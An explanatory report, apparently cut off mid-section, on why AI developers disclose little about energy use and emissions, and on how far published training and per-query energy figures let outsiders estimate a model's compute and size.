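# Why AI developers withhold energy and emissions data: competition, security and the case for disclosure

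## What do AI developers publish about energy and emissions, and why do they say they withhold the rest?

Artificial intelligence models run on electricity, and generating it usually releases greenhouse gases. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings filled with specialised chips. Data centres of all kinds accounted for 4.4% of US electricity demand in 2023, according to Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell how much of that electricity AI uses, or how much any one model uses, because most leading developers publish few figures or none.

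Defenders of withholding the data usually argue that rivals could use energy figures to work out how large a model is, how much computation went into it and how efficiently it runs. Some add that the figures would help attackers. Critics answer that customers, local communities and governments cannot judge environmental effects without data. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the industry in June 2026, "It is time to come clean" (quoted in Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026, *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*). On 3 December the environmental lawyers of ClientEarth and the Dutch digital agency Leitmotiv took a complaint about OpenAI to the UN Human Rights Council, asking its experts to clarify what climate information the company owes the public (Woollacott, 2026, *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*). The complaint rests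 on an outside estimate. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) estimates that the emissions associated with OpenAI over the five years from 2026 to 2030 could exceed the combined emissions of Norway and Ireland in a single year.

### Basic terms

A developer first trains a model by using chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A model's size is its number of parameters. The chips often run day and night, and a large training run can last for months. The developer then runs the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Training stops using energy once it is finished, while inference uses more with every request.

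Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that in 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model, along with 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. None of these figures can be calculated from another alone, because the energy a computation takes depends on the chips and the data centre, and the emissions from that energy depend on the power stations that supply it.

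Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it draws over a period. Training Meta's Llama 4 Scout model took about 3,500 megawatt-hours (MWh), according to figures collected in *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025). A site drawing 100 megawatts would use that much in 35 hours, and one drawing 5 megawatts would use it in about a month, so the total alone does not show how big the site was or how long the training lasted.

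Some of a data centre's electricity goes to cooling, lighting and power conversion rather than to the computers. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A building that takes in 120 MWh to deliver 100 MWh to its servers has a PUE of 1.2, and one with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

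Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 as emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 as all other upstream and downstream emissions, including those from its suppliers. A developer's emissions are Scope 1 if it burns gas in its own turbines and Scope 2 if it buys power from the grid. Several of the largest developers rent servers in someone else's building, and they may be able to count the resulting emissions as Scope 3.

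Companies can also count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the mix of power stations on the local grid. The market-based method lets a company subtract the clean power it has paid for through contracts and certificates, wherever that power enters the grid. In the model card for Llama 3.1, the technical summary released with the model, Meta reports training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, because it buys renewable energy to match its consumption.

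### What companies publish, from one training run to a whole company

Figures for a single training run come mostly from developers who let anyone download their models. Meta puts them on its model cards. Google reported emissions of about 1,248 tonnes for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, as Luccioni and colleagues note. Mistral, a French developer, published a study attributing 20,400 tonnes of emissions to the training and first 18 months of use of Mistral Large 2, although Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* points out that Mistral gave no total for energy. Outsiders have to estimate the figures for the best-known closed models. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took as much electricity as about 120 American homes use in a year. Outsiders had less information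 about its successor, GPT-4, and Brookings could only estimate that training it took roughly 50 times as much electricity.

OpenAI and Google have given widely cited figures for the energy used by a single query. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what a light bulb uses in a couple of minutes. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all declined to share such numbers until then, but in August 2025 Google published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. The two figures don't establish that Gemini uses less energy, because a small number of very long requests can raise an average while barely changing a median. Altman didn't explain how his figure was calculated. Google published a study, which Hugging Face classed as internal work and graded B-. Neither figure includes the energy used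 for training.

A per-query figure also means little unless readers know which model and task it covers. Luccioni and colleagues list measurements on models that outsiders can run themselves, and the chips' energy for 1,000 queries ranges from 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny language model to 3,426 for a large one, a factor of more than 50,000. How much a rival could infer about a model's size from one such figure depends on arithmetic and assumptions about hardware. The two figures from 2025 have not settled much for the public. In November 2026, Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) still concluded that there was no way to know how much carbon dioxide a single AI search causes.

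Figures for individual data centres are rarer, though more common than they were. Microsoft's 2026 environmental report gave power and water metrics for particular locations for the first time. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, called this "a significant improvement in transparency". Site figures still don't isolate AI's share of electricity use, because a data centre may serve a chatbot, a film-streaming service and a bank from the same halls. For Colossus, the group of data centres around Memphis where SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) trains its models, most of what outsiders know about the environmental effects comes from permit filings and third-party investigations. Gas turbines power the site, and some of them lacked clean-air permits when Raimonde and Maxwell wrote about it. Anthropic pays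 billions of dollars to use Colossus's computing capacity, so the site's emissions can matter to the accounts of both developers.

The large cloud companies are most open about company totals. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all report their yearly emissions, but Amazon does not state how much electricity it consumes. De Vries-Gao ranked Amazon last of the four for transparency and Meta first. Only Meta counts the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. From Meta's 2025 disclosures, de Vries-Gao calculated that this water came to about 24 times what its data centres used directly. The other three publish nothing comparable, so it is unknown whether the ratio holds for them. The company totals also do not isolate AI, so a reader of Google's cannot separate Gemini from YouTube. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara,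 told Marketplace that "there's no line item for AI" in most or any of the industry's reports.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations approaching a trillion dollars. Yet in August, Raimonde and Maxwell, writing for Bloomberg, found that neither company had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, pledged to reach net zero or published a sustainability report. They found that the public knew just as little about SpaceXAI's models. At the time, a Californian law required large companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 10 November 2026. Those reports may cover only a small part of AI developers' emissions, because a developer that rents its computers could classify most of its emissions as Scope 3, and a federal appeals court has put the Scope 3 requirement on hold.

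### Disclosure over time

Developers disclose less about energy and emissions than they did in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 into three groups. Direct disclosure meant that the developer reported energy or emissions, whether measured or estimated. Indirect disclosure meant that it gave the training compute or released the model itself, which allowed others to make an estimate. The third group disclosed nothing usable. Before 2019 no developer in the sample reported energy or emissions directly, and only 17% of models came with enough information for an indirect estimate. Direct disclosure then rose to a peak of 10% of notable models in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and fell steeply afterwards. By the first quarter of 2025 most new models had no disclosure. These models accounted for an even larger share of usage. On OpenRouter, a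 service through which software developers reach many companies' models, 84% of usage in May 2025 went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to models with direct disclosure, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. OpenRouter is only one channel, and most people who use ChatGPT never use it, but including OpenAI's own app would presumably raise the share of usage going to models without published figures.

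A separate yearly assessment by Wan and colleagues found a similar decline in disclosure. It scores large AI developers on 100 points of transparency, three of which cover the energy, carbon emissions and water behind the final training run of the company's flagship model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and by the team's count, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. Because the three points cover only that training run, Google can publish an annual emissions total and a per-query figure and still score nothing on them. AI21 Labs supplied compute, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although it was among the three most transparent companies overall, so missing figures are not always a sign of general secrecy.

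### The reasons companies have stated

OpenAI gave the best-known explanation in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company withheld details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the same week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. He said the company had worked hard on GPT-4 and many others wanted to build the same thing.

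OpenAI's list does not include energy or emissions, but it does include most of what an engineer would need to estimate them. The competitive argument for withholding energy data depends on the reverse inference, that energy figures might reveal compute and hardware. That is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's position, but the company did not state it in the report. OpenAI also cited "safety", but it was writing about the implications of powerful models, not about attackers, and did not mention threats to its buildings or power supply.

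More recent statements about environmental figures mostly do not cite competition or security. When Raimonde and Maxwell asked about the missing emissions data in August 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was working with the carbon-accounting firm Watershed to measure its footprint and comply with Californian law. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned a sustainability steering committee, a programme of commitments to local communities and talks with the company's data-centre partners ahead of the deadline. SpaceX did not respond. Neither spokesperson was reported as saying that the figures would help a competitor or an attacker.

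The cloud companies tend to speak in favour of disclosure. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its environmental footprint and that Amazon would welcome a single common standard. Amazon publishes the fewest metrics of the four companies. Google says it reports no company-wide figure for water efficiency because a global average would hide how it manages water according to local risk. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's own data that this figure would put the company last. Microsoft has gone further and argued for confidentiality in a submission to the EU on the reporting of individual data centres.

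The competitive explanation for missing energy figures often comes from journalists and researchers rather than the companies themselves. TechRadar's *Why don't AI companies talk about energy usage?* says that sharing energy data could inadvertently reveal a model's size, architecture or efficiency, but it quotes no company saying so. In Axios, Boris Gamazaychikov describes a reluctance to share "in this competitive dynamic". He co-founded the research and advisory firm Sustainable AI Group and co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*. He may well be right about what goes on inside these companies, since his firm advises businesses on this subject, but he is describing their motives as an outsider.

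### Other possible reasons

Companies may also withhold data because they face little pressure to publish it. No law requires them to disclose many of the AI-related metrics that researchers want, Axios reported in July 2026, and no common standard governs the ones they do publish. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules. Investors have also stopped pressing for disclosure. Funds with an environmental or social theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at the Yale School of Management, asked "what incentive do I really have to talk about it?" in describing the position of a company that faces neither a legal duty nor questions from shareholders.

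Some developers may not have the data. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which meter the electricity themselves. OpenAI's remark about coordinating with its data-centre partners is consistent with this explanation, though a large customer could presumably secure access to the readings in its contract.

Measuring energy use and emissions costs money and requires choices that experts disagree on. A model runs on shared machines, spread over several sites and used by several teams, so someone has to decide how much of the electricity to attribute to it. Accountants have not agreed on how to allocate the emissions from training models or manufacturing chips. "There's not a standardized way to measure those emissions yet," Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was still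 hiring a director of infrastructure and energy accounting, and OpenAI was still hiring a head of environmental and social reporting.

Of the possible motives for withholding data, companies are least likely to admit to protecting their reputation. TechRadar suggests that firms that promote AI as a benefit to everyone do not want people to associate it with rapidly rising emissions. Luccioni and colleagues give a more sympathetic account, in which exaggerated estimates from outsiders damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to publish.

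## Can the energy used in training reveal a model's compute and size?

A developer that knows the compute of a training run can estimate how much electricity it used. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, notes that companies will have to track compute anyway, for purposes such as deriving energy consumption. A rival could reverse this calculation to estimate compute from a published energy figure, then use the compute to estimate the number of parameters. The compute estimate can be within about a third of the true value if the energy figure covers a single training run and the rival knows which chips ran it. The parameter estimate also requires a guess about the amount of training text, and a bad guess can make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

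### From energy to compute

A data centre's electricity meter covers the whole building, so the rival first divides the reading by PUE to remove the overhead. What remains still includes the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment around the AI chips, so the rival has to subtract those as well. The energy of the chips alone then gives the compute:

training compute ≈ chip energy × peak operations per joule × utilisation

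Nvidia says the H100, the chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, can perform 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Its rated power is 700 watts, or 700 joules per second, so at peak speed it performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, or 5.1 × 10¹⁸ per kilowatt-hour. No training run reaches peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

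The method can be tested on Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, because Meta has published its training compute. Meta reports in the model card that training took 30.84 million H100 hours at 700 watts, which comes to 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). With that much energy, H100s running at full speed could perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival who guessed a utilisation of 30 to 45% would estimate the training compute at between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

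That figure implies utilisation of about 35%, slightly below the 38 to 43% that Meta's engineers measured while the job was running well. Interruptions could explain the gap. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults, and Meta says useful training took up a little over 90% of elapsed time.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. In a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reproduced by the news site PPC Land, 370,000 H100 hours yield 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies that the chips run at about half their peak speed. Applying the same assumption to Llama would overstate its compute by more than 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for two Chinese developers, whose H800 chips match the H100's peak speed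 but have slower memory and connections.

### Rated power and measured power

The Llama example is easier than a real case would be, because its energy figure was calculated from the chip's rated maximum of 700 watts, not metered. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) notes that Meta's reports on its Llama models assume the chips drew full power throughout. Dividing 21.6 GWh by 700 watts therefore gives the exact number of chip-hours, leaving only utilisation to guess.

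Servers can draw much less power than their rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 such servers. The manufacturer rates these servers at 10.2 kilowatts, but the heaviest training jobs averaged at most 7.8 kilowatts per server, or 76% of the rating. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model across 64 servers averaged 5.9 kilowatts per server. Estimates that multiplied the server's rated power by the hours of use differed from the measured energy by 37% on average. Estimates based on the rating of the eight chips alone were off by 27%, and were usually too low because they left out the rest of the server.

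Newkirk and colleagues imagine a cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days. Based on their measurements, the training would use 49 GWh, compared with 68 GWh if the servers ran at full rated power. A rival who knew the 49 GWh figure but assumed full rated power would underestimate the chip-hours by 28%.

The team also built a statistical model that predicts a server's power to within about 11%, so a rival can correct for most of this gap. But the rival must know what the published figure covers. Morrison and colleagues metered the chips that trained Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at intervals of less than a second. They then multiplied the chips' energy by 1.74 to cover the other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, which makes the building's energy just over twice that of the chips. If Meta had counted the same way, and its chips had drawn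 about as much power as Olmo's, the figure for training Llama 3.1 405B would have been about 42 GWh. A rival who divided that by PUE but forgot the other equipment would estimate 5.3 to 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that doesn't include the true value.

### From compute to size

For language models, engineers usually estimate compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

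Training uses about six operations per parameter for every token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. For Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens gives Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The formula can also be checked against Olmo 3, whose chips did have meters. The 32-billion-parameter version used 1,423 MWh of building energy in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Dividing by the two overheads, 1.2 and 1.74, leaves 681 MWh for the chips, which at 30 to 45% utilisation is enough for 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula gives 1.15 × 10²⁴ for 6 trillion tokens, which is within that range. A rival who knew both overheads could therefore estimate compute from energy about as well here as for Llama.

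A rival who knows the compute can't work out the model's size from the formula alone, because the number of training tokens is also unknown. A large model trained on few tokens can take the same compute as a small model trained on many. The rival also has to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters, and a popular choice is 20 to one. That ratio comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens. With this ratio, compute is 120 times the square of the number of parameters. For Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, that gives about 560 billion parameters, nearly 40% more than the actual 405 billion.

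A better-informed rival could have come closer. Before the main run, Meta trained many small models to find a scaling law, a formula that predicts the best model size for a given amount of compute. The formula gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, so a rival with a similar law would have estimated the model's size almost exactly. But this works only when a developer picks the size that makes the best use of its training compute. Small models are cheaper to run, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta trained its smaller ones for much longer than is optimal by that measure.

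The model card gives chip-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models, so a reader can try the rival's method on each. The table uses assumed values of 30 to 45% utilisation, 20 tokens per parameter and, for the two smaller models, 15 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Energy at rated power | Compute a rival would infer | Compute from parameters and tokens | Size a rival would infer | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
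| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 GWh | 1.6–2.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 114–140 billion | 8 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9 GWh | 7.5–11 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 250–306 billion | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 GWh | 3.3–4.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 520–640 billion | 405 billion |

For the smallest model, the inferred size is at least 14 times too large. Even the compute estimate is off by a factor of two to three. The reported hours imply chip utilisation of about 14% for the 8B model and 25% for the 70B model. Either training the smaller models used the chips less efficiently, or the hours include work that the formula leaves out. An outsider cannot tell which, even though this developer publishes more than most.

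Other models are further from 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so a rival using the rule would have guessed 51 billion parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is 4,500 tokens per parameter, and a rival using the rule would guess that the model had 120 billion parameters.

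An error in estimating compute causes a smaller error in the estimate of size, because size depends on the square root of compute. A rival who overestimates compute by a factor of two overestimates size by only 41%. The ratio of tokens to parameters is much harder to estimate, and going from GPT-3's ratio to Qwen3-8B's changes the size estimate by a factor of about 50.

If the developer also announces how many tokens it trained the model on, outsiders can calculate the model's size directly from its compute. Energy per query might serve as a substitute for the token count, since it depends partly on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

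### Sparse models, unknown chips and low precision

The formula assumes that every parameter works on every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they send each token through only a small part of the network. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them, its active parameters, for any given token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens with 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ used for Qwen3-8B, even though Trinity Large has 50 times as many parameters in total. Applying the 20-token rule to Trinity Large's compute would give 105 billion parameters, about eight times the active number and a quarter of the total. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU's AI Act, also treats complex architectures as a problem for compute estimates.

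A rival who doesn't know which chip was used doesn't know its peak operations per joule. The compute estimate is proportional to that number, so a chip twice as efficient as the H100 would double the estimate. Developers may also use more than one kind of chip. The Olmo team trained its models on H100s, which drew about 600 watts each, and generated artificial training data on AMD processors, which it counts at about 200 watts each.

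Knowing the chip is not quite enough to work out compute from energy, because the chip's speed also depends on the number format. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers (FP8). If its power stays at 700 watts, the same energy figure could correspond to two values for peak compute, one twice the other. In Denain and Wu's sample of models from two Chinese developers, only one used the 8-bit format, but a rival could not have learned that from the energy used in training.

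### Energy used outside the final run

The energy figure discussed so far covers one successful training run, but most of the electricity that goes into a new model may be used elsewhere. Morrison and colleagues put the total electricity used to develop Olmo 3, which comes in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter sizes, at 12.3 GWh. The final training runs for all versions used less than 2 GWh of this. Experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings took 82.2% of the chip-hours, excluding those used to generate artificial training data. Generating that data took another 4.9 million chip-hours and caused slightly more emissions than all the final runs together (675 tonnes against 647).

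A rival who mistook the 12.3 GWh for the energy of one run would infer 9 to 13 × 10²⁴ operations, eight to twelve times what it took to pretrain the larger Olmo model. The rival could correct for this, but the right correction has changed quickly. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that all of development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For Olmo 3 the ratio of chip-hours was 5.6, while the Olmo team's previous models had needed only about twice the final run.

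Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, adds a different kind of error. Olmo 3 comes in an ordinary version, which answers at once, and a reasoning version, which first writes out long chains of thought. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model used 98 MWh in its own post-training stages, 17 times the ordinary version's 5.7 MWh. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. One group of chips wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, at around 600 watts each. Another group updated the model and sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers, at 130 to 220 watts, so no single utilisation figure describes both groups.

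Combining the training stages hardly changes the estimate for Olmo, because the reasoning version's extra post-training used only about 7% as much energy as pretraining. The proportion may be higher at companies that invest more in reasoning, and Morrison and colleagues expect it to grow. If it does, the model's size would become harder to infer from a figure that combines pretraining and post-training.

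### How much each kind of figure gives away

Chip-hours reveal more about a model's compute than energy does, because a rival can use them without estimating power draw or the overheads from servers and cooling. Meta publishes its chip-hours. A developer that wanted to reveal less could publish only the energy used in the run, leaving a rival to guess the chip and the overheads as well as the utilisation.

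Estimating compute from location-based emissions also requires the carbon intensity of the grid. Meta's 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. A rival who saw only the tonnes would have to choose a carbon intensity, and there are several possible values even for a known place. For Iowa, Newkirk and colleagues give a regional average of 428 grams, and 806 grams for the power stations that run only when demand rises above its base level. With those values, 8,930 tonnes would correspond to 21 GWh and 11 GWh respectively. The 332 grams that the Olmo team used for its Texas site would give 27 GWh. With utilisation also unknown, the inferred compute could range from 1.7 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Allowing for a very clean grid would widen the range much further, because a site running on hydroelectric or nuclear power can use a great deal of electricity for each tonne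 emitted.

The emissions factor can also change between one developer's releases. ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure* records 1,999 tonnes of emissions and 7.38 million chip-hours for Llama 4. If Meta again counted 700 watts per chip, the factor is 387 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 6% less than for Llama 3.1. Google's total for its first Gemma models reveals less, because it is not split by model or stage.

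Market-based emissions reveal almost nothing about compute. Meta reported zero for both its 8B and 405B models, although the larger one used 21 times as much energy. A developer that fears imitation could publish these figures without risk, but the public would learn equally little from them about electricity use.

A single training run's energy use is also hard to work out from a company's yearly total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide margins of error. A rival would first have to subtract the energy used to answer users' requests, then pick a share for final runs within this range, and then divide the result among all the models trained that year. The choice of share alone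 could change the result by a factor of more than two. A share of spending also isn't the same as a share of energy, since research jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

A yearly energy total reveals roughly how much computing power a company has. That is commercially interesting, but outsiders already estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Share offerings can reveal more. When MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong, they disclosed what they had spent on research compute, and Denain and Wu hope for similar figures when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic sell shares.

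### What a rival could do with the answer

If a developer publishes the metered energy for one run and names the chips, a rival can work out the training compute to within a third. The rival could then forecast how well the model should perform. Meta's engineers made this kind of forecast for the 405B model, using its planned compute and the results of much smaller models, and their prediction of its score on a science test was only slightly too low. If a developer's model does much better than its compute suggests, the developer probably has better data or methods, and the rival learns roughly how large the advantage is. Denain and Wu list learning that something is possible as one of the ways followers catch up, because it shows them where to direct their efforts. This is a real drawback of disclosure, and it is greatest for a company with an unusually efficient method.

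The rival still wouldn't know the method. Meta has published Llama 3.1's chip-hours, emissions, compute, size and architecture, but only a general description of its training data. Its paper describes how it filtered web pages and gives the final mixture as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Nobody could rebuild the training text from that, though the European Open Source AI Index slightly overstates the gap when it concludes that outsiders know nothing about the data. Meta attributes its progress since earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale, and an energy figure would have revealed only the scale.

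Training energy also doesn't reveal a model's architecture. The 405B model has 126 layers, and no one could work out that number from the 21.6 GWh used to train it. Nor does the energy figure reveal the order of the training stages, the rewards in reinforcement learning or the hundreds of choices that a team settles by experiment. A figure for the whole of development would show how much energy a company had used on such experiments, but not which of them had worked.

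Rivals have more direct ways of learning about methods. Denain and Wu list publications, rumours, analysis of how a finished model behaves, and training on its answers. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for such training. But MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests that even these sources don't save a follower from most of the experimentation. Epoch AI points out that a rival that learned every detail on the day of a release would still need the chips and perhaps three months for its own training run.

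## Can energy per query reveal how large and how efficient a model is?

A rival may care more about the energy a model uses per answer than the energy used to train it, because energy per answer affects the developer's running costs. That energy depends on the model's size and on how efficiently the developer runs it, but both are hard to infer from an energy figure. The figure Google published in 2025 for its Gemini apps narrows down the model's size only to within a factor of about 50. Such figures are a better guide to what an answer costs to produce.

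### Where the energy goes

A language model first reads the prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and spend most of their time on arithmetic. During decode, they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token, along with stored results from the conversation so far, so the arithmetic units often wait for data.

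Operators reduce this waste by batching requests. The chips fetch the parameters once and use them to generate the next token of many users' answers. Yang and Armour (2026) explain in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* that power rises much less than output as the batch grows, so batching can cut the energy per token several-fold. Memory limits the batch size because each conversation needs room for its own stored results. Longer answers need more room, so fewer fit in a batch. When Yang and Armour let models write up to 128,000 tokens, each of the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as each of the first 8,000.

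The rest of the energy goes to the servers' ordinary processors and memory, to idle machines kept in reserve for busy periods, and to cooling and power conversion.

Engineers estimate the arithmetic with a simple rule:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, four fewer than training. A 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters therefore takes about 10¹⁴ operations.

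### What Google measured and what it left out

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the servers that run the Gemini apps and estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The active AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this (58%), and the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 (25%). Idle machines and the building's overhead each added about 0.02. The total was 1.72 times the energy used by the active AI chips.

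The team also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which is closer to what laboratory benchmarks measure. It counts only the energy used by the chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Two legitimate measurements of the same service can therefore differ by a factor of 2.4.

Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies a starting figure of roughly 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. It lists sparse designs, lower-precision numbers, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and larger batches among the likely causes, but does not say how much each contributed.

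Google calculated its "median" of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt by averaging the energy per prompt for each model behind the apps, ranking the models by that average, and finding the one that served the middle prompt. The figure is the average for that model, which the study does not name, rather than the energy of the middle prompt itself. The median can therefore jump when the middle prompt moves from one model to another, even if neither model has become more efficient.

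Besides training, the study excludes data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres, and it covers only text prompts, not images or video. Its water figure of 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, leaves out the water that power stations use. The figure was still circulating in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026) pointed out this omission in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. The emissions figure of 0.03 grams is market-based. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton praises the study's level of detail but says it lacks a definition of "prompt", figures per token and any indication of how much the most demanding prompts use.

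Google counted the prompts that each model received for its calculation, but it published neither the counts nor their total. It also withheld the models' sizes and the average number of tokens. Google gave no reason for these omissions in the study, though it did explain some of its other choices. It used a median because a few very demanding prompts distort the mean, and it left out external networks because it doesn't control them. Savannah Goodman, Google's head of advanced energy labs, told reporters that the company started with text because that was what people asked for most consistently, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). She also said there was little consensus on how to measure even text.

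OpenAI has published far less. Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query comes from a two-sentence aside in a blog post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced in full. Elsworth and colleagues object that nobody can compare the figure with other estimates without knowing what it covers. Assuming OpenAI's overheads resemble Google's, the chips use about 0.20 watt-hours per query if the figure covers the whole data centre, and the whole service uses about 0.58 if it covers only the chips. Altman also didn't say whether the average includes image requests or the long hidden reasoning of some models.

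### Working back to the model's size

A rival who wants the size of the model behind Google's figure can start from the chips' share, 0.14 watt-hours or 504 joules, and rearrange the rule above:

active parameters ≈ chip energy × operations achieved per joule ÷ (2 × tokens)

The rival has to guess both the number of tokens and the operations per joule. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens for a typical ChatGPT answer but cites a large collection of chatbot conversations in which answers averaged a little over 260, so 200 to 1,000 tokens is a reasonable range.

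Operations per joule are harder to estimate. An H100 drawing 70% of its rated power achieves about 10¹¹ operations per joule if it reaches 5% of its peak speed (its utilisation) with 16-bit numbers, and about 10¹² if it reaches 25% with 8-bit numbers. Expert estimates of utilisation differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI assumes 10% for inference, while *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) gives 30 to 60% as typical. Google mostly runs its own chips, which adds another unknown.

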